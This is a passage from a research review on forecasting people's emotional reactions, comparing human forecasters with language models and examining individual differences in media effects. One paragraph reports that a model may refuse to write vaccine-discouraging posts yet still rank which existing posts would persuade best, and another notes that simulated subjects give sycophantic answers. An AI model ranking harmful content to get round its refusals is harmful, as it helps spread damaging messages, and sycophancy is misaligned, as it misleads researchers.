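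Cappella (2018) replied to O'Keefe by defending the ratings as a valid measure of persuasiveness. Noar, Barker and Yzer (2018), in *Measurement and Design Heterogeneity in Perceived Message Effectiveness Studies*, objected that the existing studies differ greatly in design and in how they measure perceived effectiveness. This is a reasonable argument against treating 58% as the accuracy of every kind of rating. The figure is probably also somewhat too low, because sampling error can put two similar messages in the wrong order. But a designer choosing between two similar drafts would still learn little from the ratings.

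O'Keefe's comparison is about persuasion, but it is also the right kind of test for forecasts of emotional impact, even if it may be easier to say how a text feels than whether it will change someone's behaviour. A developer choosing between two chatbot replies needs to know whether the one that judges rate as gentler actually upsets users less.

### Warnings and questions about trauma

A trigger warning is a rough forecast that a text or film may distress its audience. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experiments on the effects of such warnings. Warnings made people feel worse while waiting for the material, but had no effect on how they felt in response to it.

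The material in these experiments was often upsetting, so the warnings could be correct without helping anyone prepare. The meta-analysis shows that a warning can change how people feel about a text beforehand without changing their reaction to it. If researchers ask people who have just read a warning how distressing a text will be, the answers may partly reflect the warning.

Ethics committees often assume that questions about abuse or sex are riskier for participants than ordinary psychological tests. Yeater, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards*, had 504 undergraduates complete either surveys on these topics or tests of cognitive ability. The survey group reported slightly more negative emotion, though the averages were very low in both groups. They also reported more positive emotion and found the task less mentally taxing. Participants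 rated everyday stresses as more distressing than taking part in the study.

The committees hadn't quantified the distress they expected, so we can't tell how large their error was. The averages could also hide a few people who reacted badly, although Yeater and colleagues found that extreme answers were rare. Undergraduates may not be typical of people with severe trauma, either.

Some participants underestimate how much a study will upset them. Newman, Walker and Gefland (1999), in *Assessing the Ethical Costs and Benefits of Trauma-Focused Research*, asked women what it was like to take part in such studies. A minority had been more upset than they expected, although the vast majority didn't regret participating. The women compared the experience with their expectations only afterwards, and being upset might have changed how they remembered those expectations. If their memories were right,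 an ethics committee can be too pessimistic about participants in general while some participants are too optimistic about themselves. A warning based on the average reaction would then be too mild for the people who need it, and most people wouldn't need one.

### Why the errors differ

One possible explanation is that people forecast others' feelings differently from their own. In *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, Barkan (2024) argues that the impact bias should be larger for others, because people usually live through the events they forecast for themselves and can learn from their errors, but they never experience what another person feels. Barkan also cites Igou's finding that people overestimate how bad a setback will be for others because they know less about how others cope, and that this error is smaller for people they know well.

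The direct evidence in Barkan's own study is about gambling. Participants said whether they or someone else should accept a second bet if the first was won or lost, and decided again once they knew the result. After a win, people deciding for themselves became more cautious than they had planned, but those deciding for a close friend became more willing to take the risk. This shows that people treat the two cases differently, but the study measures choices about risk rather than feelings, so it only indirectly supports the claim about the impact bias.

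Barkan's argument fits ethics committees and people who expect criticism to hurt. It doesn't fit writers of gratitude letters, who also forecast someone else's reaction but underestimate it. So the direction of the error must depend on more than whether people are forecasting for themselves or for someone else.

Epley and colleagues argue that writers of kind messages focus on finding the right words, while readers care more about the warmth behind them. Among people who imagined offering support, 76% said their first thoughts were about competence, such as what to say, compared with 25% of those who imagined receiving it. In one of Kumar and Epley's experiments, writers underestimated recipients' ratings of their letters by 2.3 points out of 10 for competence and 1.1 for warmth.

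Worrying about wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Kumar and Epley asked 701 outsiders to read one of the letters from the first experiment and predict the recipient's reaction. The outsiders had no writing of their own to worry about, but they predicted a mood of 3.3, hardly better than the writers' 3.1 and well below the recipients' 4.1. Writers' predictions of the recipient's mood also correlated more strongly with how warm they thought the letter would seem (.57) than with how competent (.32). Kumar and Epley say outsiders instead miss the warmth because it is meant for the recipient and only the recipient feels it.

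An experiment with cupcakes supports this. Epley and colleagues report that people expected recipients to feel equally good whether they got a cupcake by chance or as a random act of kindness. Recipients felt better when it was an act of kindness, and people underestimated their reaction only in that case.

Scopelliti and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which may explain errors in both directions. People start from their own feelings but adjust too little for the other person's different position. In their first experiment, 38% of people who recalled bragging thought the listener had felt a positive emotion, which falls between the 66% who mentioned feeling one themselves and the 14% of listeners who did.

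Kumar and Epley's gratitude letter writers underestimated how good their recipients would feel. They rated their own mood after sending the letter at 2.6 and predicted 3.1 for the recipients, who reported 4.1. The braggers enjoyed the exchange more than their listeners did and overestimated the listeners' pleasure, so both groups' predictions erred toward their own feelings. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* likewise found that people relied on how grateful they felt when they judged how grateful their partner was.

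This account has the advantage of giving a rule for when an error will be positive or negative. None of these studies tested it by changing the writer's mood to see whether the prediction changed too. Outsiders who read the letters also made nearly the same prediction as the writers, without having written one. While reading, they may have happened to feel much as the writers did, or something else may have lowered both groups' predictions.

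What forecasters know also affects their predictions, but knowing more doesn't always help. A writer knows the reasons for her gratitude so well that she underestimates how much they will surprise the recipient. Outsiders, who didn't know the reasons either, predicted recipients' surprise more accurately. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how surprising the content would be, writers predicted 4.5, outsiders predicted 6.4 and recipients reported 5.7. But outsiders were no better than writers at predicting awkwardness, so neither group clearly knows more about how the recipient will react.

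Knowing the reader personally doesn't reliably prevent errors either. The partners in the compliment study had known each other for ten years and still made the usual error. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) argues that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate, because they rely more on their own perspective with friends than with strangers. Familiarity may help people judge relative levels of feeling more than absolute ones. In the study of romantic partners, people accurately judged the relative level of their partner's gratitude but underestimated it overall.

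People overestimate some reactions and underestimate others, so it is hard to correct their forecasts with one adjustment. Suppose a developer cuts every predicted reaction by a quarter to correct for the impact bias. Forecasts for the newspaper story about the careless parents would still be far too high. The predicted pleasure of a gratitude letter would fall from 3.1 to 2.3, even further below the 4.1 that recipients reported, and the predicted annoyance at a boast would also become less accurate. A larger cut would help with the newspaper story but make the other two errors worse. The developer would need measured reactions to each kind of message to know which way to adjust.

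## How well models predict average reactions

Language models can predict fairly well which of several messages or images will affect people more on average. In the largest test, a model was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. But models usually overestimate the effects, and they predict arousal much less accurately than valence. The evidence comes mainly from survey experiments, photographs and short stories, so it applies only indirectly to chatbot replies.

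### Two ways of getting a forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the chatbot's reply about the unanswered message will affect readers. The simpler method is to give a model the reply and ask how distressed an average person would feel after reading it, on a scale from 1 to 7. A model's answers vary between runs, so she asks perhaps 50 times and takes the mean as the predicted reaction. To predict the reply's impact, she has to ask the same question about a neutral reply and subtract that result from the first.

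The other method, which researchers often call silicon sampling, is to simulate an experiment. The researcher writes profiles of many hypothetical readers, with details such as age, gender and political views. For each profile, the model is given one of the two replies and answers the distress question as that reader would. The researcher then averages the answers for each reply, and the difference between the averages is the predicted impact.

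In a simulation, the researcher can present each reply to the same hypothetical reader, who has no memory of the other reply. This gives her values for both $Y_i(t)$ and $Y_i(c)$, which nobody can observe together in a real person, but both values are the model's predictions. All the answers in a sample of 1,000 profiles come from one model, so averaging them won't remove any error they share. A larger silicon sample therefore makes the forecast more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

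Simulating a situation with a language model and asking the model to predict the outcome directly can give different forecasts. *Automated social science language models as scientist and subjects* describes a system that uses language models to propose explanations of social situations and then test them in simulations, including an auction. Prices in the simulated auctions closely matched auction theory, but the model's direct predictions of those prices were inaccurate. When the researchers gave the model the causal structure it had proposed for each situation, it correctly predicted the direction of the effects but couldn't reliably predict their size. The researchers compared these predictions with theory and simulations, so we can't tell from these results which method better predicts how real people react.

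### Predicting the results of experiments

The largest test of simulation is a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. All 70 experiments had been registered in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar's team used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the experimental materials. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect.

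The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. In an earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at .85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. If predicted and measured effects both follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order with probability

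$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of $r = .85$ corresponds to ordering about 82% of pairs correctly. By the same formula, the 58% that O'Keefe found for people's ratings of persuasive messages corresponds to a correlation of about .25. This comparison favors GPT-4, though, because O'Keefe compared pairs of messages with the same purpose, while two effects drawn from 70 different experiments will often be far apart and easy to order.

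GPT-4's accuracy can't be mainly due to memorizing published results. The correlation was .90 for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in its training data, and the *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that weren't public by the model's cutoff date. People's pooled forecasts were about as accurate as the model's. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that combining the two gave better predictions than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different errors.

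GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. According to Bickley, its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If it exaggerates small and large effects by the same factor, the calibration slope is about 0.5. Forecasts twice the real size would lead the developer with the 0.35-point threshold to block three of the four texts in the earlier example instead of one.

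The correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is a very large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome, such as dozens of messages meant to encourage vaccination. GPT-4 was still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts. The lower correlations are more relevant to a developer choosing between drafts, because she also has to compare several texts meant to do the same thing.

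An accurate ranking also helps someone who wants to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help somebody pick the most effective ones from an existing set. Safeguards that only stop a model from writing harmful posts would not prevent this. The same problem would arise with a model that can predict which of several insults will hurt most.

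The archive covers social science in general, so these correlations don't measure accuracy for emotional impact specifically. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) is a little more relevant because it tested forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated .89 with the measured effects, compared with .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was only .07. This is one experiment, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a reason not to treat GPT-4's results as the limit for current models. In the *Nature* study, several open-weight models (models anyone can download) also produced high correlations. These correlations don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still predict effects twice as large as the real ones.

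Models predict interactions, in which the size or direction of an effect depends on a second factor, less reliably than main effects, such as one message working better than another. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and others, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulations recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are harder to detect in human experiments too, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the original findings.

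### Predicting emotion ratings

More direct evidence comes from asking models to predict how strongly an image or text will affect people's emotions. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,676 images from three collections that psychologists use to provoke emotions. Between 39 and 70 people had rated each image. The models predicted how much of each emotion an image would elicit in an average person, and the researchers averaged 50 answers for each image and rating scale.

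The models ranked the images well. Across all emotions, their average correlation with the human ratings was between .71 and .82, depending on the collection. But they tended to overestimate how strongly viewers would react. Predictions missed the human average by 0.93 points on the seven-point scales and 1.29 on the nine-point scale. These errors include predictions that were too low as well as too high.

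Predictions of arousal were the weakest. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025), which tested several models on words and photographs, found the same. The table shows the correlations for each study's best overall model.

| Material | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | GPT-4o | .90 | .79 |
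| Photographs (OASIS) | GPT-4o | .89 | .81 |
| Photographs (NAPS) | Gemini 3 Flash | .93 | .74 |
| Photographs (IAPS) | Gemini 3 Flash | .87 | .58 |
| AI-generated images | Gemini 3 Flash | .97 | .39 |

The human ratings of arousal are noisy. For the AI-generated images, the average ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated at only .69. A model that predicted the true averages perfectly would correlate with the human averages at at least .83 (the square root of .69), because only the human averages would contain sampling error. Nowicki and colleagues treat .69 as the ceiling for a model, which is too low and makes the models' shortfall on arousal look smaller than it is.

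One reason for the weak arousal result may be that disgusting or frightening content is visible in the picture itself, while arousal depends more on context and on how people interpret the word. On the same AI-generated images, Gemini 3 Flash predicted quite well how calming viewers would find a picture (.86). So a model that predicts arousal poorly may still predict whether people will find something soothing, which matters more for a reply to a worried user.

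Newer models made smaller errors. Gemini 3 Flash's average error on one set of photographs was 0.99 points, about a quarter lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.34, and the drop was slightly smaller on the AI-generated images. Gemini 3 Flash reasons before it answers and the older model, as tested, did not, so it isn't clear whether reasoning or newer training made the difference. Newer models weren't always better at naming the emotion that viewers had rated highest. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4.1 on both sets of photographs, with F1 scores of .83 and .79 on one of them, but Gemini 3 Flash scored .61 on the AI-generated images, down from .70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

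Results for videos and images are similar. In *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, 519 people and GPT-4 rated 354 videos and 300 images on 48 emotions and other dimensions of feeling. GPT-4 predicted the human ratings with high accuracy, and the researchers could also use its ratings in place of human ones to map emotional responses in the brains of 97 people. The brain result can't rule out inflated ratings, because a linear model of brain activity fits equally well if every rating is doubled.

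The results for text are more mixed. The high correlations in the table are for single words, and Ogg and colleagues asked models to rate a word "for Happiness" without specifying whether to rate the word's meaning or a reader's feeling. This distinction matters much more for a chatbot's reply than for a word like "funeral", because a reply full of warm words can still annoy its reader.

Short stories are a better comparison. *Emotionally Aligned?*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, used 11 stories that 106 people had already rated. Each was 100 to 200 words long and written to evoke a particular emotion. Four models' ratings of basic emotions such as joy, fear and shame explained 60% to 68% of the variation in the human ratings. Their ratings of anxiety, despair, irritation and rage explained only 18% to 37%, though GPT-4o's explained 61%. LLaMA 3.2, one of the smaller models, tended to exaggerate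 emotions, especially shame and sadness.

The models' typical error was smaller for the second group of emotions (0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the basic emotions (0.08 to 0.09), so the drop for the second group may not reflect a serious weakness in predicting distress. People's ratings of these four negative emotions probably varied much less between stories, which left less variation for a model to explain. The models had more trouble choosing a single label. GPT-4o was the best at rating the intensity of the four negative emotions, but its choices among them explained none of the variation in people's choices. Each model answered only ten times per story, and a model that picks the same label every time can't reproduce a split among human readers.

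Models have more trouble when the emotion labels are more specific. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotions, with 251 different labels in all. Models had difficulty predicting these labels and sometimes missed cues in the context. The study tested recognition of a writer's emotion, so it provides little evidence about readers' reactions. It suggests that a model may identify the general kind of distress a user is in but not exactly what is bothering her.

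### Answering as if the model felt something

A researcher can ask a model how people would feel or how the model itself feels. Asking about its own feelings is also useful for some purposes, but the answers can differ greatly from human reactions.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, gave the same game to 1,017 people and 4,068 players simulated by four models. Each player watched someone divide 30 points fairly or unfairly with another person and could pay to punish an unfair division. Before deciding whether to punish, players reported their own valence and arousal on scales from −100 to 100. The prompts gave each simulated player a persona but didn't ask it to predict how humans would feel.

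After unfair divisions, the models' reported feelings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. Their reported arousal was also higher than people's after both fair and unfair divisions. A developer who used these answers to forecast human distress would greatly overestimate it. Her error in estimating the effect of unfairness, however, would also depend on the model's answers after fair divisions.

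Valence reports from OpenAI's o3-mini were 26 points too low after unfair divisions and 21 points too high after fair ones, so they exaggerated the difference by 46 points. GPT-3.5's reports were 40 points too low after unfair divisions and 46 points too low after fair ones. These errors almost cancel out, so its reports underestimated the difference by only 6 points. GPT-3.5's reports were therefore much less accurate than o3-mini's about people's feelings in each condition, but more accurate about how unfairness changed them.

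A model in a silicon sample also answers as a person who is having the experience, so the exaggeration found in the game could carry over to simulated readers. However, describing a reader and asking for her likely answer isn't quite the same as asking a player how it feels. Asking about the average person avoids the role-play, but the image study shows that it doesn't remove the exaggeration.

### Whether models have an impact bias

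Models that predict effects twice as large as the real ones seem to be making the same mistake as people who overestimate how badly a breakup will affect them. The models could have learned this from their training text, which contains many forecasts of how awful or wonderful something will be. People also probably write more about strong feelings than about feelings that faded quickly.

If models had picked up the human error, their forecasts should be closer to what people predict than to what people go on to feel. The repeated newspaper experiment by Levine's group would be a good way to test this. A model with the human impact bias should, like the forecasters in that experiment, be fairly accurate about the moment after reading but greatly overestimate how bad readers feel two minutes later. Gratitude letters would be another test, because people underestimate how good these make recipients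 feel. A model that had learned from human forecasts would underestimate this too, whereas one that exaggerates everything would predict too much pleasure. The studies described so far found that models overpredict, but none made these comparisons, so they don't show that the models have the human impact bias.

Stereotyped answers may also cause overprediction. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. In the tests by Ogg and colleagues, every model's ratings of the same word or image also varied less than human ratings, on every scale. Suppose a text raises distress by 1 point in 30% of readers and doesn't affect the rest, so the average effect is 0.3 points. If a model treats the upset reader as typical and gives her answer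 for 60% of the profiles, it predicts an effect of 0.6 points. A model that treated the unaffected reader as typical would predict too small an effect, so stereotyping explains overprediction only if models usually pick the more dramatic reaction.

Uniform answers can also inflate an effect, because researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rise of 0.3 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If simulated answers vary half as much, the same rise is 0.4 standard deviations, so the model would appear to double an effect that it had predicted perfectly in points.

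The way models use rating scales may matter as well. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 to 50. They described the ratings with the curve

$$\text{feeling} = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where $x$ is the amount, $\beta$ is the strength of the feeling at £1, and $\rho$ is how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. If $\rho$ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the feeling. If it is close to 0, almost any amount gets nearly the same rating.

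When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, $\rho$ was between 0.01 and 0.37. For the two models the researchers studied most closely, it was about 0.16 to 0.20, so they rated winning 20p roughly half as high as winning £12. When the same two models rated all the amounts in one prompt, $\rho$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and they rated 20p 2% to 3% as high as £12.

These were first-person answers about money, and Marks and Vollberg didn't test whether the pattern holds when a model predicts a user's feelings. If it does, a model that rates one reply at a time will rate a slightly clumsy reply almost as upsetting as a cruel one. That would look like an impact bias for minor events, but it would happen because the model had nothing to compare them with. A developer could reduce it by having the model rate several replies together. This is easy to try, although ratings that are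 better spread across the scale can still be too high overall.

The training text also seems to bias the models' ratings. Eight of the nine models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, whereas people rated them about equally in the same task. A base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as a chatbot, showed the same asymmetry. Chatbot training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though the researchers tested just one base model, with a slightly different prompt. They suggest that the models may have picked up the asymmetry from human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. If the asymmetry also affected predictions of users' reactions, models would exaggerate the comfort a reply gives more than the distress it causes. In the fairness game, however, the models greatly exaggerated negative feelings, so it would be unwise to assume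 that either kind of error is always larger.

Finally, a model's answers may be skewed toward what the researchers hope to find. Anthis notes that simulated subjects often give biased or sycophantic answers, and that models don't generalise well to new settings (Stanford University, 2025). A simulated subject could report comfort because a message is obviously meant to comfort. Real participants can guess the purpose of a study too, but some skim the message or are distracted, which makes measured effects smaller.

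Several of these causes could operate at once. Uniform answers and odd use of scales have the most direct support, because researchers have observed both in models' ratings. But those observations don't show how much of the doubling in the *Nature* study these two causes explain.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Before trusting a simulated sample, researchers often check whether its answers resemble people's, for example by comparing the averages. This doesn't test whether the simulation correctly predicts the effect of a message.

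Suppose people's average distress is 3.0 after a neutral reply and 3.2 after the reply being tested, and a simulation predicts 2.9 and 3.3. Each average is off by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale, which most people would call realistic, but the predicted effect is 0.4, twice the real effect of 0.2. Small errors in opposite directions matter a lot when the effect is small, and a single message usually has a small effect.

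Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how closely the two kinds of accuracy are related. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. Three small models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on scales from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers fitted two standard regression models to the human data.

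The language models' predictions of individual people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly more than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their predictions of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The regressions were trained on the human results, so the comparison is unfair to a model that has to forecast an experiment nobody has run. Still, it shows that methods with similar errors on individual answers can differ twofold in their errors on average effects.

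Trying to make the answers more realistic could even make predictions of effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose between prompts using only participants who received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers gave the model examples of answers from similar people, but it increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which told the models to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher who selected for realism wouldn't have chosen it.

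The simulation's accuracy on people's answers in a country was also a poor guide to its accuracy on effects there. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only .10, and two other experiments on climate messages, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

The models were worst at predicting behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only .11 in the human data but .39 in one model's simulated data. The model seems to have overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. When the researchers reversed the persuasive force of the interventions, predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should, but predicted effects on action changed in no consistent direction. A prediction that a reply will make the worried user feel better may therefore be more trustworthy than a prediction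 that she will write to her friend again.

These are attitudes and actions rather than emotions, and larger models might do better. But the argument doesn't depend on climate change or on a particular model, because an average and a difference between averages are different quantities. *Visual Affect Analysis* and the other rating studies mostly test whether models can predict averages. They offer some evidence about predicting differences, since a model must get many differences right to rank images correctly, but the images differ far more than two drafts of a chatbot's reply.

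*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise concludes that silicon sampling sometimes approximates human behaviour but is unreliable, and mainly studies ways to use model predictions without replacing human participants. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tried to improve the simulations themselves. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, they trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. This brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies the models hadn't seen. The simulated answers became more realistic, but a developer who wants to predict the impact of a reply would still have to check whether the estimated effects had improved too.

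## Why one text affects readers differently, and whether models can tell

People seem to react differently to the same text, but the effect on a particular person is hard to measure, and language models haven't predicted it well. In a test on news posts, a model given 32 of a reader's earlier ratings matched the reader's other ratings exactly only 44% of the time. Much of what looks like a personal reaction is either noise or the reader's usual way of answering.

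### Differential susceptibility

In 2013, the media psychologists Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter proposed the differential susceptibility to media effects model to explain why media affect some people more than others. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) describes this susceptibility as depending on a person's disposition, stage of development and social surroundings. Some of these factors stay the same for years, such as a tendency to compare oneself with others, while moods and relationships can change within days or months. If the user in the opening example often fears rejection, she may take the chatbot's question about her friend's week as a hint that she is overreacting, though the same question might not bother her the next morning.

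In *Five Challenges for the Future of Media-Effects Research*, Valkenburg and Peter (2013) note that media studies typically find small to moderate effects at best, as do studies in other social sciences. A small average could hide large effects on a few people. Valkenburg (2016) defines a media effect as a change within a person, so researchers have to measure the same people many times to find out. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't measure such changes directly.

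*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch adolescents on their phones six times a day for a week. Each time, the adolescents rated how happy they felt at that moment, from 1 to 7, and reported how long they had used social media in the past hour. The researchers then compared each adolescent's happiness after hours with and without passive use, such as reading messages or watching other people's posts. On average, the adolescents were 0.14 points happier after passive use, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the estimated effect was positive for 46% of them, negative for 10% and close to zero for 44%.

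Valkenburg's group at the University of Amsterdam later followed 387 adolescents for three weeks, with up to 126 surveys each. *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Well-Being* (2024) sorts these adolescents by how three types of social media use affected their happiness. *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (Valkenburg, 2021) does the same for self-esteem. *Adolescents' social media experiences and their self-esteem* (Valkenburg, 2021) instead examines whether self-esteem rose when adolescents had more pleasant experiences on social media. The table's cut-off is the smallest standardised effect that the researchers counted as a benefit or harm.

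| What varied | Outcome | Cut-off | Positive effect | Near zero | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any passive use (63 people) | Happiness | .10 | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Three types of use | Happiness | .05 | 26% | 45% | 28% |
| Time on social media | Self-esteem | .10 | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Pleasantness of experiences | Self-esteem | .05 | 78% | 19% | 3% |

The shares depend a lot on the cut-off. An effect of .07 counts as near zero in two rows and as a benefit in the other two.

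The last row also suggests that adolescents are more alike than the other rows imply. Two adolescents can each spend ten minutes on social media, one reading invitations and the other reading insults. Some of the differences in how social media affects adolescents therefore probably come from what they saw. However, the adolescents judged how pleasant their own experiences were, so those judgements may already include part of their reaction.

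The platform adolescents use also seems to matter. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) analysed 44,211 daily diaries that 479 adolescents kept over 100 days. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. For 13.6% of the adolescents, social media use improved one of these outcomes and worsened another.

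None of these researchers randomly assigned adolescents to use social media, so the "effects" they report are associations. If an adolescent mostly opens Instagram when she is bored, it would seem to harm her even if it cheers her up a little.

### Effects that cancel out

Suppose 1,000 people read a chatbot's reply. It makes 50 of them feel worse by one point, makes another 50 feel better by one point and doesn't change how the other 900 feel. The average effect is

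$$\frac{50 \times (-1) + 50 \times 1 + 900 \times 0}{1000} = 0$$

A forecaster who predicts an average effect of zero is exactly right, but the prediction gives no hint that the reply upset 50 people.

A randomised experiment wouldn't easily reveal them either. If researchers gave half of the readers this reply and the other half a neutral text, the groups' mean ratings would differ only by chance. If the standard deviation of ratings were 1 point after the neutral text, it would be about 1.05 after the reply, provided the effects are unrelated to how people would otherwise feel. With 500 people in each group, researchers couldn't reliably detect that difference, and even if they did, they couldn't tell from it which readers the reply had upset.

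They could instead ask everyone how they feel before and after reading, but ratings fluctuate even when nothing has happened. If the error in each rating has a standard deviation of half a point, about 80 of the 1,000 readers would appear to feel worse by at least a point, and about 80 would appear to feel better by at least a point, even if the reply affected nobody.

### Noise in estimates for single people

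Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) raise a similar objection to the person-specific studies in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*. Beyens and colleagues had grouped the 63 adolescents by their estimated effects without considering how uncertain each estimate was. When Vuorre and colleagues reanalysed the data, they could be 95% confident for only one adolescent that the effect was larger than 0.14 points in either direction, which is roughly the smallest change people notice on such a scale. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive and don't show that social media had no effect on them.

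A rough calculation explains why. Each adolescent completed about 35 surveys, around two thirds of them after passive use, and answers typically strayed about 1 point from what the statistical model predicted. The standard error of one adolescent's effect is then about

$$1.02 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{23} + \frac{1}{12}} \approx 0.36$$

points, more than twice the size of the effect that the researchers were looking for. To reduce it to 0.07, they would need about 400 surveys after passive use and another 400 after hours without it. At six surveys a day, that would take about 19 weeks even if the adolescent never missed one.

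People may still react differently. Vuorre and colleagues also estimated how much the effect varies across the population the adolescents came from. Assuming that effects follow a bell curve, they estimated a mean of 0.17 points and a standard deviation of 0.42. The resulting shares are quite different from the original ones and very uncertain.

| Association of passive use with happiness | Original share | Population estimate | 95% interval |
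|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10% | 23% | 8% to 39% |
| Near zero | 44% | 24% | 17% to 37% |
| Positive | 46% | 53% | 36% to 69% |

The original method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. This is sensible when there is little data on each person, but it makes people look more alike than they are. The adolescents' individual estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.27. So the original study overstated the certainty of its estimates for individuals but may have underestimated how much people differ overall.

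The new shares also assume that the effects follow a bell curve, and a bell curve with this much spread always puts some people below zero. Even if passive use made half of adolescents much happier and harmed nobody, the estimated share harmed would still be above zero.

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) argue in an earlier critique, *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, that effects vary between people in nearly every area of psychology, so finding such variation is not much of a discovery unless researchers can explain it. They recommend either looking for factors that explain which groups react differently or studying individuals in depth.

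Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) respond to this critique in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*. They agree that there is noise around every average and call their group's early method suboptimal. In later studies, the group collected far more data per person, set the smallest meaningful effect in advance and tested whether each person's effect was significant.

More data helps, but not enough to settle the matter. Adolescents in the three-week study completed about 97 surveys on average, which would reduce the standard error in the calculation above to about 0.22 points. Valkenburg and colleagues report that browsing lowered happiness for 20% of adolescents, "of which 5%" was significant, and raised it for another 20%, "of which 3%" was significant. The 5% and 3% could be shares of all the adolescents or only of those in each group, but either way, few results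 were significant. A conventional test would find a significant effect in each direction for about 2.5% of adolescents even if browsing affected nobody, although the study's method probably gives fewer false positives because it pulls estimates towards the average.

Valkenburg and colleagues have better evidence that some differences are real. Browsing had a negative effect on 25% of adolescents who felt envious while doing it, compared with 13% of those who didn't, so envy may partly explain why the effects differ. Their method can also detect larger individual effects. Social media use increased distraction in 76% of adolescents, and 38% of the effects were significant.

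### Whether people's reactions stay the same

If some people stay more susceptible than others over time, the same people should stand out when researchers repeat the study. Pouwels and colleagues tested this with 297 of the adolescents, who completed another three weeks of surveys about six months later. The correlation between a person's estimated effects of social media use in the two periods was .11 for happiness, .25 for self-esteem and .05 for closeness to friends. Average happiness correlated .73 between the periods. The first surveys therefore predicted quite well who would be happy in the second period, but hardly at all whose happiness would rise with social media use.

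Noise would produce low correlations even if people's true reactions never changed. The researchers also asked about social media use slightly differently in the second period, and the first COVID-19 lockdown came between the two. These problems make it hard to tell how much people's reactions changed.

Pouwels and colleagues suggest that stable factors may account for about half of the variation in the effects on happiness and self-esteem, because about half of the adolescents stayed in the same category. That seems too high. For happiness, 40% of adolescents were in the near-zero category both times, while only 6% had a positive effect both times and 3% a negative one. A correlation of .11 suggests that stable differences explain only about a tenth of the variation in the estimates.

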